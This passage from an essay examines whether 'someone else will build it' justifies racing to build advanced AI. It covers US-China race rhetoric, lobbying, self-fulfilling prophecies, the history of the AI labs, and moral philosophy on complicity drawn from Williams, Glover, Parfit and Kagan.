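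Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most drastic claims, before Amodei's essay appeared. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," and suggested that the American defence budget would offer no protection. Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* noted that he seemed to be addressing Americans who objected to data centres near their homes. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes his shortest statement of the case: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

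A week later, Bessent was more measured. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China*, he told a House committee that the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate" for AI, with safeguards, and insisted that "it does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". He also accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. If he is right, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, and he can't assume that China would keep its pace during an American pause. ChinaTalk makes this point to argue that a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than many people think.

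Officials kept making this argument that autumn. On 30 September, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, rejected a pause, and a few days later Trump put him in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." He also denied that the country had to choose between speed and safety, pointing out that it had promoted both aviation and aviation safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

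Later in October Clayton named Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors alongside China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. An official with that longer list could keep making the argument even after a deal with Beijing. But none of those three countries is known to have a company near the frontier, so naming them supports only a much weaker claim about how soon someone else would get there.

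Not everyone in Washington agrees. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

### Dominance or a steady lead

American officials make two claims about what China would gain by winning the AI race. One is that the winner could dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently. The other is that the leading country would become richer, better armed and more influential, much as it would by leading in any important technology.

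Aschenbrenner bases his case on dominance, as does Bessent in his September 8 remarks. The Commission's recommendation suggests the same argument, since it treats AGI as something that one country acquires first, but it doesn't explain what the winner could do to the loser. The Action Plan and Johnson base their case on a steady lead. So does Clayton, for the most part, although he doesn't say what would follow from being second. Trump's slogan, "Whoever wins AI wins," is ambiguous. It sounds like a claim about dominance, but in Shenzhen he talked about prosperity and growth.

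Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race needs a finish line, so they don't count the claim about a steady lead as a case for racing. They point out that there is no such thing as a GDP race. Without a decisive advantage, the winner can't dominate the losers, at least if the losers act together, and they may catch up later.

The difference also affects how much trust a pause requires. Suppose that a mutual pause is worth 3 to the United States and racing is worth 2 whatever China does. Let x be the value to America of pausing while China continues, and p the chance that China pauses too. Pausing is the better choice if

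3p + x(1 − p) > 2

Let x be America's payoff if it pauses while China races. If China would use its victory to dominate America, x might be −10, and America should pause only if it is more than 92 per cent sure that China will pause too. If America would merely fall behind for a few years, x might be 1.5, and America should pause if it thinks the chance that China will pause is above one in three. These invented numbers leave out the bonus for racing alone that makes the earlier example a prisoner's dilemma. With that bonus, America would race however much it trusted China.

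The required confidence also depends on the value of racing. That value has to include the chance that the winner loses control of its own AI, in which case it makes little difference who won. Someone who thinks this is likely might value racing at 0 instead of 2. Even if x is −10, the required confidence then falls from 92 to 77 per cent, which is still a lot of confidence to place in a rival government.

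### Why officials don't trust a pause

The officials' strongest point is that no international agreement limits the pace of AI development. The nearest thing to one covers only military use. In November 2026 Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Even a written version would leave both countries free to build AI as fast as they liked.

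Compliance would also be hard to check. Satellites can find a missile silo, but inspectors of an AI agreement would need to know what a data centre's chips were computing, and a forbidden training run may look much like permitted commercial work from outside. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei thinks an agreement with authoritarian governments would need either strong verification or limits so narrow that cheating would not give a country an existential military advantage. He thinks it would be much harder to broadly limit the pace of development than to prohibit certain dangerous uses or test models for acute risks, because the incentive to defect could be enormous.

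If America races when China would have been willing to stop, both countries take a risk they could have avoided. But if America stops and China turns out to be hostile and determined, America may not get a second chance. A government whose first duty is to its own citizens will tend to give the second mistake more weight, particularly if it believes the claim about dominance.

Amodei accepts most of this and still wants to slow down, by as much as the American lead allows. He thinks tighter chip controls could widen that lead over the next three to five years. He therefore disagrees with Trump less about China than about how to use a lead. If a government won't use any of its lead to take more care, being ahead may keep a rival from power but won't make its own AI safer. Trump's claim that winning would help address the risks depends on whether he is willing to use the lead for that purpose.

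### Beijing's description of the debate

Chinese officials did not take sides between Amodei and Trump. Asked about the slowdown on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Beijing, without naming the speaker.

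*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, went further, citing Chinese experts who said the two American camps shared the aim of containing China and preserving American technological dominance. They had some grounds, since Amodei calls in his essay for tighter chip controls against China as well as a slower pace. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that "No company will actually slow down" and said each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. Ma distrusts an American pause for much the same reason that Bessent distrusts a Chinese one. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said Americans assume that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

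Neither Guo nor Xi has matched the American argument by saying that China must build superintelligence first. Xi came closest in July, when he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", but he used the point to argue for open-source AI and international cooperation. Public statements like these are limited evidence of China's actual aims.

Victor Gao, who is not an official but is vice-president of a think tank, the Centre for China and Globalisation, made a matching claim. NDTV Profit quotes him as saying that China is committed to leading in AI because "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." Anyone in Beijing who believed Bessent's account of what victory brings would have the same reason to fear an American victory, so American officials who repeat that account are also making the case for China to race.

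## The charge that the claim is self-serving and self-fulfilling

Critics make two charges against people who say that advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does. The first is that the claim is self-serving, because companies and officials benefit when others believe it. The second is that it is self-fulfilling, because believing it makes it true. You can accept either charge without the other. A salesman can make money from a true claim, and depositors who believe a false rumour that their bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money, even though they gain nothing from the rumour.

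*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was one of the earlier academic criticisms of race talk. It treated talk of a race as a danger separate from any actual race, since either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. But it also accepted that the talk reflected real changes, as companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI.

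By May 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was blunter, and called a paper on the subject *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He objects to the story that the United States and China are already sprinting towards a decisive strategic advantage. He doesn't rule out such an advantage, and in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), he finds it "plausible that at some point" the leader could hold its advantage indefinitely.

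The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, finds it weird that many of the big players want to believe two incompatible things: that AI is dangerous enough to slow down for, and that America must beat China to it. "Someone else will build it" reconciles the two by letting a company warn about the technology and keep building it. The claim's usefulness to the company is a good reason to check it.

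### Race talk in lobbying

In *When the chips are down* (April 2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace how technology companies used the story of a race with China to push for particular policies. Much of the evidence also appears in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a companion article by one of the four. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. According to AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, industry later used the same argument against a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms. Neither proposal had much to do with AGI, and companies were using the race to resist regulation well before most politicians had heard of superintelligence.

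The proposed moratorium on state AI laws is the clearest recent case. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting suggestions for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI wrote that state rules could weaken the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Google asked for "federal pre-emption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. In the lobbying for the ban, the head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned, "we can't let China get the upper hand" (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*).

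The proposed ban on state AI laws would have benefited any company subject to those laws, and Congress had no comparable federal law ready to replace them. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so the argument that someone else will build advanced AI is less politically powerful than some of its critics suggest.

A year earlier, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because, he said, it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The warning about China may therefore not have been decisive.

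Companies have also used the race to ask for money and favourable policies. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's 2025 suggestions for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the competition to support faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, and looser copyright limits on training data, all of which would help OpenAI whether or not China was racing.

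Anthropic and Nvidia agree about the race, but that premise doesn't settle which chip policy is right, and each company has picked the one that suits its business. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter export controls. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to those developers, calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

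People also make the claim for reasons other than profit. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) finds that state actors and policy pundits largely drive the framing, because they see AI as key to national security and ideological competition. Some of the officials behind the Biden administration's chip controls had backgrounds in research on catastrophic risk. They may have been wrong, but they weren't selling anything, and they seem to have been worried about who would get AGI first.

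### How much a motive proves

A motive to say something doesn't make it false. It does mean that we learn less from hearing it said.

Self-interest makes testimony weaker evidence for a claim, but it doesn't turn that testimony into evidence against the claim. Invented numbers can illustrate this. If you think there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI would arrive about as soon without a particular company, you might hear the head of that company say that it would. He profits if you believe him, so he would probably say so 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. Your confidence should rise to about 54 per cent. If you instead heard it from an independent expert who would say it 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent if it were false, your confidence should rise to 80 per cent.

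If the head of the company instead said that the world would wait years longer without him, your confidence should fall to 20 per cent, because he would rarely say that unless he had to. This is why statements against interest matter. In the New York Times in June 2025, Amodei opposed the moratorium on state laws, although it would have spared his company too. Anthropic's record is mixed, however, because three months earlier it had urged the White House to remove barriers to "rapid AI deployment". Amodei's call in September 2026 for a slower pace, and Altman's agreement with it, also seem to go against their interests.

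The AI Now Institute argues that warnings of existential risk portray flawed systems as all-powerful and reinforce the idea of an arms race, which attracts adoption and investment. A Raconteur columnist calls fearmongering "a well-oiled feature of the AI business model". Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that the warnings also distract regulators from harms that AI is already causing.

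The charge seems right about some warnings. A company that says its product could overthrow governments is admitting a danger, but it is also advertising the product's power. The charge is less convincing about calls to slow down, since customers impressed by a powerful model still want the next one soon. But the leading companies could gain from a slowdown that applied to everyone, which would save them money and preserve their lead. The test is whether the speaker has already given something up. A company that has only called for a general slowdown has given up very little so far, far less than if it had stopped first.

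Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, passes this test. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he believed this would cost him equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their equity, but he didn't know that it would when he refused, so it's hard to explain his conduct as marketing.

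Still, Kokotajlo's sacrifice lends credibility to the claims that AGI may be near and that OpenAI might handle it badly. It is no evidence about whether AGI would have arrived just as soon without OpenAI, which a justification for racing needs to show. Employees and executives have often gone against their own interests to warn of danger, but hardly any have done so to argue that their company makes no difference to when AGI arrives.

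The critics' claims deserve some discounting too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which under its old name, Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million and funded two of the groups that shaped Biden's policy. Professors benefit from making striking claims about powerful companies. Self-interest is so common in this debate that pointing it out can't settle much, and the measured gaps between developers are better evidence than anyone's motives.

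### How a belief could make itself true

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief about a situation that prompts "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors withdraw their money, others see the queue and join it, and the bank fails.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) adds two conditions to the definition. The belief must cause the behaviour that makes it true, so a different belief would have led to a different outcome. At least some of the people involved must also misunderstand this and think they merely noticed an existing fact. A bank that fails because it had already lost its depositors' money doesn't count, even if a rumour came first.

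The claim that someone else will build AGI fits the pattern fairly well. Suppose one lab working alone would take 30 years on average to build it, with the same chance of success every year. Two labs working independently would take 15 years on average, and if one gave up, the expected wait would go back to 30. Six labs would take five years, and if one gave up, the wait would rise only to six.

So "others will build it nearly as fast" is false for each lab when there are two and roughly true when there are six. If the other four joined because they believed it, they made it true and brought AGI ten years closer. Each of the four can now truthfully say that its own exit would change little, but that doesn't justify having joined when there were only two. All six could still delay AGI by stopping together.

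Biggs's second condition fits less well, since some founders know that they are adding to the competition. He contrasts prophecies with conventions such as driving on the left, which British drivers follow because other drivers do, not because they think the left is naturally better. If labs race only because the others race, and know it, their race is closer to a convention. That would be good news, because people who understand a convention can agree to change it.

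The belief can make itself true through investment as well as through new labs. In a 2023 pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic told investors that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". An investor who believes this has to invest now, and the money buys the chips that bring those models closer. The prediction that no one could catch the leaders has held up less well, since Arbel and Tokson describe labs changing places on the leaderboards every month.

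However, money can't make a technology work before people know how to build it. AI Now describes how the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, partly because it feared Japan would dominate AI. The initiative failed to meet its own goals. Fear among depositors is enough to cause a bank run, but belief in a race can't produce AGI unless the research succeeds. Belief can therefore change when AGI arrives only within limits set by the science.

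Rivals may also react to talk of a race. Arbel and Tokson argue that each country's investment looks like aggression to the other, which then invests more and confirms the original fear. Samm Sacks, who works on China at the think tank New America, saw a small example in Shanghai in July 2025, when the American Action Plan came out during an AI conference. The plan's opening line described "a race to achieve global dominance", and a Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark isn't much evidence, but it is the kind of effect we should expect if the charge is right. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht makes a related complaint about people who treat AI's absorption into national security as inevitable.

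Finally, governments may drop rules that would have slowed AI development. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", and thinks something similar happens in Beijing. China's 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before launching a service, but the final version dropped the blanket requirement. It still kept strict controls on content, and Abiri admits that the evidence about Chinese motives is circumstantial.

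So far this looks like the weakest channel. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, but according to Arbel and Tokson the order had required only basic safety reporting from developers. Removing that requirement is unlikely to have brought AGI forward by much. The larger effect may be that legislators never wrote stronger rules, but nobody can measure it.

### From DeepMind to the later labs

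Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to newspaper reports. The purchase gave DeepMind far more computing power, but it also gave other people a reason to worry about Google.

OpenAI was their answer. Its backers announced $1 billion in pledges in December 2015, but the nonprofit eventually received only about $130 million in donations, so at first the new lab added little to what Google was already spending. It raised much more when it turned to investors. Microsoft put in $1 billion in 2019 and about $13 billion in all. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which persuaded many people that making language models larger would keep making them better. OpenAI had built the model on the transformer, a design Google researchers had published in 2017, so it needed Google's research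 to overtake Google.

Some OpenAI researchers, alarmed by the company's pace, left to start Anthropic in 2021. They raised about $700 million in just over a year, most of it from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and his circle, who were interested in AI safety and might not have given the money to another AI company. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by spring 2022, and says it chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it.

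Anthropic's restraint may have made no difference. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot and rushed to release their own, ChatGPT, so as not to fall behind. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. Ten weeks later Google, which had demonstrated a conversational model in 2021 without opening it to the general public, announced its chatbot, Bard. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

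If the Atlantic's account is right, a lab founded by people who thought OpenAI was moving too fast caused OpenAI to move faster, simply by existing. At first this only brought forward the release of ChatGPT, since OpenAI already had the underlying model. It affected capabilities later, when ChatGPT's success brought in money for much larger models, including a new multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft within two months.

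The later labs continued the pattern. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI to counter Google, set up xAI in 2023 to counter OpenAI, around the time he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and in 2024 founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Investors believed in it enough to value it at $30 billion by March 2025, although it had nothing to sell. Meta, which already had a large research lab, created a new one for superintelligence that summer.

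OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each began partly as a correction to an earlier lab, and each gave others a reason to hurry. This is strong evidence that the belief led people to join the race, but weaker evidence that it made AGI come sooner, because we don't know what the same researchers and investors would otherwise have done. If OpenAI had never existed, Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google, and might have built something like GPT-3 there.

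### Would there have been a race anyway?

The obvious reply is that nobody needed to be persuaded to race. A system that could do most intellectual work would be worth an enormous amount of money and would make the scientists who built it famous. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The companies would have had plenty of reason to compete even if China had never published an AI plan. Even Arbel and Tokson, who think the national race is largely a harmful metaphor, expect that "normal competitive pressures would continue to hold" without it.

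I think the reply is much stronger for the years after ChatGPT than for the years before.

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, when general-purpose AI offered almost no revenue. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, which was already near the front of the field. Money alone doesn't explain why these people started new labs. Their own explanation was that others were going to build AGI and might do it badly. Since 2022, demand from customers has given companies enough reason to race, so the belief may have started a race that would now continue without it.

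The two charges are also in some tension. If a founder says "someone else will build it" only as cover for wanting to be rich, he would have built it anyway, so the belief didn't cause him to build it. If the belief did cause him to, he was sincere. Biggs raises the same problem about one of Merton's examples, asking whether white Americans denied black children a decent education because they believed them less intelligent, or professed the belief to justify what they already wanted to do. Both charges can still be true of different people. A cynical lobbyist can frighten a sincere senator, whose vote then helps bring about what the lobbyist described.

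Better evidence could distinguish between the accounts. According to Biggs, economic historians study bank runs by checking whether a bank's earlier finances predict its failure. They treat panic as a possible explanation for what the finances can't predict. Researchers could similarly predict each AI lab's spending and release dates from its revenue, chip prices and its latest research results. If news about a rival's plans made a lab spend more or release sooner than predicted, that would support the charge of self-fulfilment. Internal documents would also help, particularly those from the weeks before a release. The Atlantic's report about ChatGPT is evidence of this kind, and it supports the critics.

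The change of government in Washington provides a rough test of how the belief in imminent AGI affects policy. Transformer reports that many Biden officials held that belief and used the race to justify restricting chip exports. Several Trump officials reject it, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called it "a distraction". They still talked about a race, but used it to justify removing regulations and selling American technology abroad. This suggests that the belief affected which policies the government chose, but that a government can race without it.

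What would slow the race depends on what is causing it. If labs are hurrying mostly because they expect others to hurry, believable news that a competitor has slowed should lead them to slow down too. If they are hurrying for the revenue, they will see the same news as an opportunity, and only a change in the rewards, such as making developers liable for the damage their systems do, is likely to slow them.

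## Whether it matters morally that someone else would do it

Suppose a developer is right that if it dropped out, another lab would build the same system just as soon. Philosophers disagree about whether that would excuse the developer. Most of their debate took place decades ago and was about weapons research.

Bernard Williams gave the standard example in *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a 1973 book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. A man named George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his family is strained because his wife has to work. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George refuses because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man answers that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to someone with no such scruples, who will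 probably push the research harder.

Utilitarians, who judge acts by the well-being that results, would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams doubts that this is right, and doubts even more that it is obvious. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, he objects that utilitarians have no room for the idea that we are responsible for our own acts in a way that we aren't for other people's.

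Williams adds a harder case, in which Jim, a visitor to a South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty innocent people. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. A utilitarian would hold Jim responsible for the twenty deaths if he refuses, since he could have prevented nineteen of them. Williams calls this "negative responsibility" and thinks it overlooks Pedro's own intentions. If the captain told Jim, "You leave me with no alternative," he would be lying. An AI company that says its rivals leave it no alternative also has a choice, however unpleasant its options are.

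Williams still supposes that Jim should shoot. His principle gives special weight to what we do ourselves, but enough lives can outweigh it.

George's case also supports racing less than it seems to. He would do some good by taking the job because he would do the research less energetically than the other man. That could justify taking the job and working slowly, but a developer that wants to build AGI as fast as possible would have to be better than its replacement in some other way.

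### The charge of keeping one's hands clean

A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can make a very strong case that George should take the job. If he refuses, the laboratory makes the same weapons, perhaps sooner, and his children are worse off. The only gain from refusing is that George has no part in making the weapons, which hardly matters to the people they kill.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover defended this way of thinking in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003). He calls the opposing view the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the novelist's statement in his Nobel lecture that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that other people will probably suffer if someone refuses to take part in order to stay blameless. He also thinks we confuse judging people with judging acts.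 If Jim couldn't bring himself to shoot, we might admire the trait that stopped him and still think he chose wrongly.

The argument is just as strong when applied to AI. Suppose a careful lab could lower the risk of a disaster from 30 to 20 per cent by taking part, without changing when advanced AI arrives or how anyone else behaves. If it stayed out to avoid being implicated, it would be treating its own record as more important than a one-in-ten chance of saving everybody.

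Williams had already considered the complaint that refusing is squeamish. He thinks it works only on people who are already utilitarians, because it asks George to treat his revulsion as an unpleasant experience to be weighed against others, whereas George regards the revulsion as his judgement that the job is wrong. Glover replies that we can examine such feelings and sometimes dismiss them, as an atheist might dismiss his guilt about missing church. That's fair, but it doesn't show that George's revulsion is like the atheist's guilt. Most people who think about chemical weapons for a while still feel the revulsion.

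### Small shares and shared harms

Even consequentialists put limits on the excuse. Glover's best-known limit comes from a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people at lunchtime, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later they want to do it again but feel guilty. Then they notice that each plate holds a hundred beans and that nobody can feel the loss of a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers are as hungry as before, but the bandits go away "pleased to have done no harm", in the passage that Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) reprints.

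Glover draws a "principle of divisibility" from this. When a harm comes in degrees, an act whose effect is too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm. Each bandit took a hundred beans, so each is responsible for the loss of one lunch. The principle doesn't cover cases with a sharp threshold, such as an election, where an extra vote for a candidate who is already winning doesn't change the result.

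The bandit example is a good answer to a company that calls its share of the world's AI research too small to matter. It doesn't answer "someone else will", because it assumes that no one replaces a bandit who stays at home, so every villager keeps a bean. If George refuses the job, another chemist does the work instead.

Derek Parfit came closer to that problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example of the Harmless Torturers, which McMahan (2021) restates, a thousand torturers each press a button that gives the same thousand victims an imperceptible shock. Together the shocks cause terrible suffering, though no torturer makes any victim noticeably worse off. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody on its own. He thought this also held for redundant acts, so if two people shoot a man at the same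 moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither can excuse the act by saying the other would have killed him anyway.

Parfit's principle applies fairly well to several labs building dangerous AI. Like each of the gunmen, each lab can truthfully say that the outcome would have been the same without it. The principle applies less clearly to George, because the other chemist isn't making weapons and would start only if George refused. Oddly, the excuse may therefore be better for a lone developer who cites a possible successor than for one of several developers who cite each other.

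It's also unclear what the principle requires of one lab. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) raises the general problem that even if a group has a duty to act differently, a member may have conflicting duties of his own. All six labs together might have a duty to stop, but it wouldn't follow that one of them must stop while the other five continue.

### A small chance of making a large difference

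Kagan prefers to consider the chance that your act makes a difference. He imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases don't change the number of chickens that farms raise, but if you don't know how many the butcher will sell today, there is a 1 in 25 chance that an order for 25 more depends on your purchase. Your expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. Kagan assumes that the chicken suffers more than you enjoy eating it, so he concludes that you shouldn't buy it, even though your purchase will probably make no difference.

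He allows one exception. Suppose you know from a reliable source that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. The butcher will order two crates whether or not you become the 67th buyer, so a consequentialist has no objection to your purchase unless it encourages other people to buy chickens.

A developer who says that its exit would change nothing is claiming to have had that phone call. In practice, it might think there is a 90 per cent chance that its exit would change nothing and a 10 per cent chance that it would delay AGI by a year. The expected delay is then 1.2 months. At the earlier figure of half a percentage point of risk per month, taking part adds 0.6 of a percentage point to the risk of disaster. If a disaster would kill eight billion people, that is 48 million expected deaths. A large enough advantage in safety could still outweigh them, but the developer has to count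 them even though they probably won't happen.

Later in 2011, Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan that a chance of making a difference isn't enough to show that an act is wrong, because the expected harm may still be smaller than the benefit. In the chicken example, the expected harm outweighs the benefit because the size of the order matches the number of sales that triggers it, which may not be true in other cases.

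Nefsky also rejected Kagan's answer to the torturers. Kagan imagines a machine with a thousand switches, each of which adds too little current for the victim to notice. The victim reports no pain when all the switches are off and agony when all are on, so his answer must change at some switch. Kagan infers that the victim can feel the difference made by at least that switch. Nefsky replied that the answer could change even if the feeling didn't, because there is no sharp line between pain and its absence. If she is right, no single contribution triggers some harms, and we can't condemn each contribution to them by multiplying a small chance by a large effect.

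An AI race has some obvious triggers, such as a launch that makes a rival bring forward its own, but the gradual loss of caution across an industry may be more like the current in the machine. Kagan's method therefore remains usable for estimating delays despite Nefsky's criticism, but it may miss part of an extra lab's effect.

### What refusing changes

Glover accepts that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference to the outcome. But he thinks acts that seem to make no difference often do make one, according to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on his paper.

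Glover points out that a scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research. An applicant he beat to the job probably wasn't choosing jobs by their usefulness, and might do something useless instead. Accepting the job may also lead colleagues who respect him to think better of weapons work. If he refuses on principle, he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite, whereas a rejected applicant who only complains about the job market does nothing to discredit the field.

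A scientist who takes the job and secretly works slowly must also deceive his employer every day, and Glover doubts that he can keep this habit out of the rest of his life. This weakens the case for George taking the job to sabotage the research, and the same problem applies to anyone who joins an AI company hoping to quietly slow it down.

These effects can also reinforce themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. A refusal that seems pointless can matter if it helps start or stop a spiral.

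Glover admits that side effects won't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might be right to take the job. He contrasts such a person with Bertrand Russell, whose choices people noticed. Williams agrees that George isn't prominent enough to set a precedent. The excuse is weakest for the heads of the leading AI companies, who use it most publicly, because others react to what they do. When they start a lab, investors and rivals respond, as the history of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests, and when Amodei called for a slower pace, Altman replied.

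### Coal left in the ground

Coal companies and the agencies that license them often say that if one mine doesn't open, customers will burn the same amount of coal from somewhere else. They have had to defend this claim in court.

In *WildEarth Guardians v. BLM*, environmental groups challenged four federal leases covering about two billion tons of coal in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The Bureau of Land Management had concluded that national carbon emissions would be about the same with or without the leases, because other mines would supply the coal instead. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected this conclusion as arbitrary. The Bureau had no evidence that other mines would replace all of the coal, and the court found the assumption irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

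If a large source of cheap coal disappears, the price rises, so other mines produce more and power companies burn less coal or switch to gas. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in price leads other mines to produce 2 per cent more and buyers to use 0.5 per cent less. For every 100 tons that stay in the ground, other mines will supply 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80 tons, and nobody will burn the other 20. Other mines will replace all the missing coal only if buyers ignore the price or the mines can supply any amount at the old price.

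The court told the Bureau to redo its analysis but didn't cancel the leases. It was enforcing a law about environmental assessment, and it didn't decide whether mining the coal would be wrong.

In *Gloucester Resources* (2019), Brian Preston, chief judge of the Land and Environment Court in New South Wales, went further. He refused permission for an open-cut mine that would have produced coal for steelmaking. The company argued that steelmakers would otherwise get their coal from new mines elsewhere. Preston found that this was not certain. He also found the logic flawed, since an unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable just because a hypothetical project might cause the same one. He had other grounds for refusal, including the mine's effects on the scenery and the nearby town.

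Preston's second argument is moral and resembles Williams's point about responsibility for our own acts. But Preston was comparing a definite mine with an uncertain alternative, so he didn't have to decide what to do about a replacement that was sure to come.

The parallel with AI is imperfect. When a lab closes, its rivals can use its engineers and chips, so they may replace more of its work than other mines would replace of a closed mine's coal. On the other hand, rivals copy ideas from the labs ahead of them, so closing a leading lab may also slow its rivals, which has no equivalent in coal mining. The burden of proof is still the same. When a large producer leaves a market, others normally replace only part of its output, so a developer who claims complete replacement should show evidence, such as how far behind its competitors are.

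### The dispute over "Against SURA"

The same disagreements returned in November 2026 over Alexander's defence of Plan C, in which careful companies race ahead so that they can pause at the brink. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, replied that building something that might kill everyone is "deontologically evil", meaning wrong in itself, whatever the results. Alexander had compared working at an AI company to using its models. This appalled thezvi, because a customer's subscription has a tiny economic effect, while an engineer is actively making the dangerous thing. He saw the comparison as another form of "if I don't do the evil thing, someone else will", an argument he rejects completely.

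But thezvi says that he isn't a deontologist, and that a cost-benefit analysis can sometimes justify doing something slightly evil. He insists only that people who do it shouldn't pretend otherwise. This puts him fairly close to Williams's view of the Jim case. On this view, a developer has a strong reason not to build and needs a very good reason to do it anyway. A slight improvement in the odds would satisfy a strict consequentialist but probably not thezvi.

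Someone who calls the act wrong in itself has to specify which act they mean. "Building something that might kill everyone" covers a one-in-a-billion risk as well as the 25 per cent risk that Alexander fears. Glover had the same worry about absolute prohibitions, because he couldn't see how anyone decided what went on the list. One possible answer is that the wrongful act is imposing a large risk on people who haven't agreed to it, and a rival's willingness to impose the same risk doesn't mean those people have agreed.

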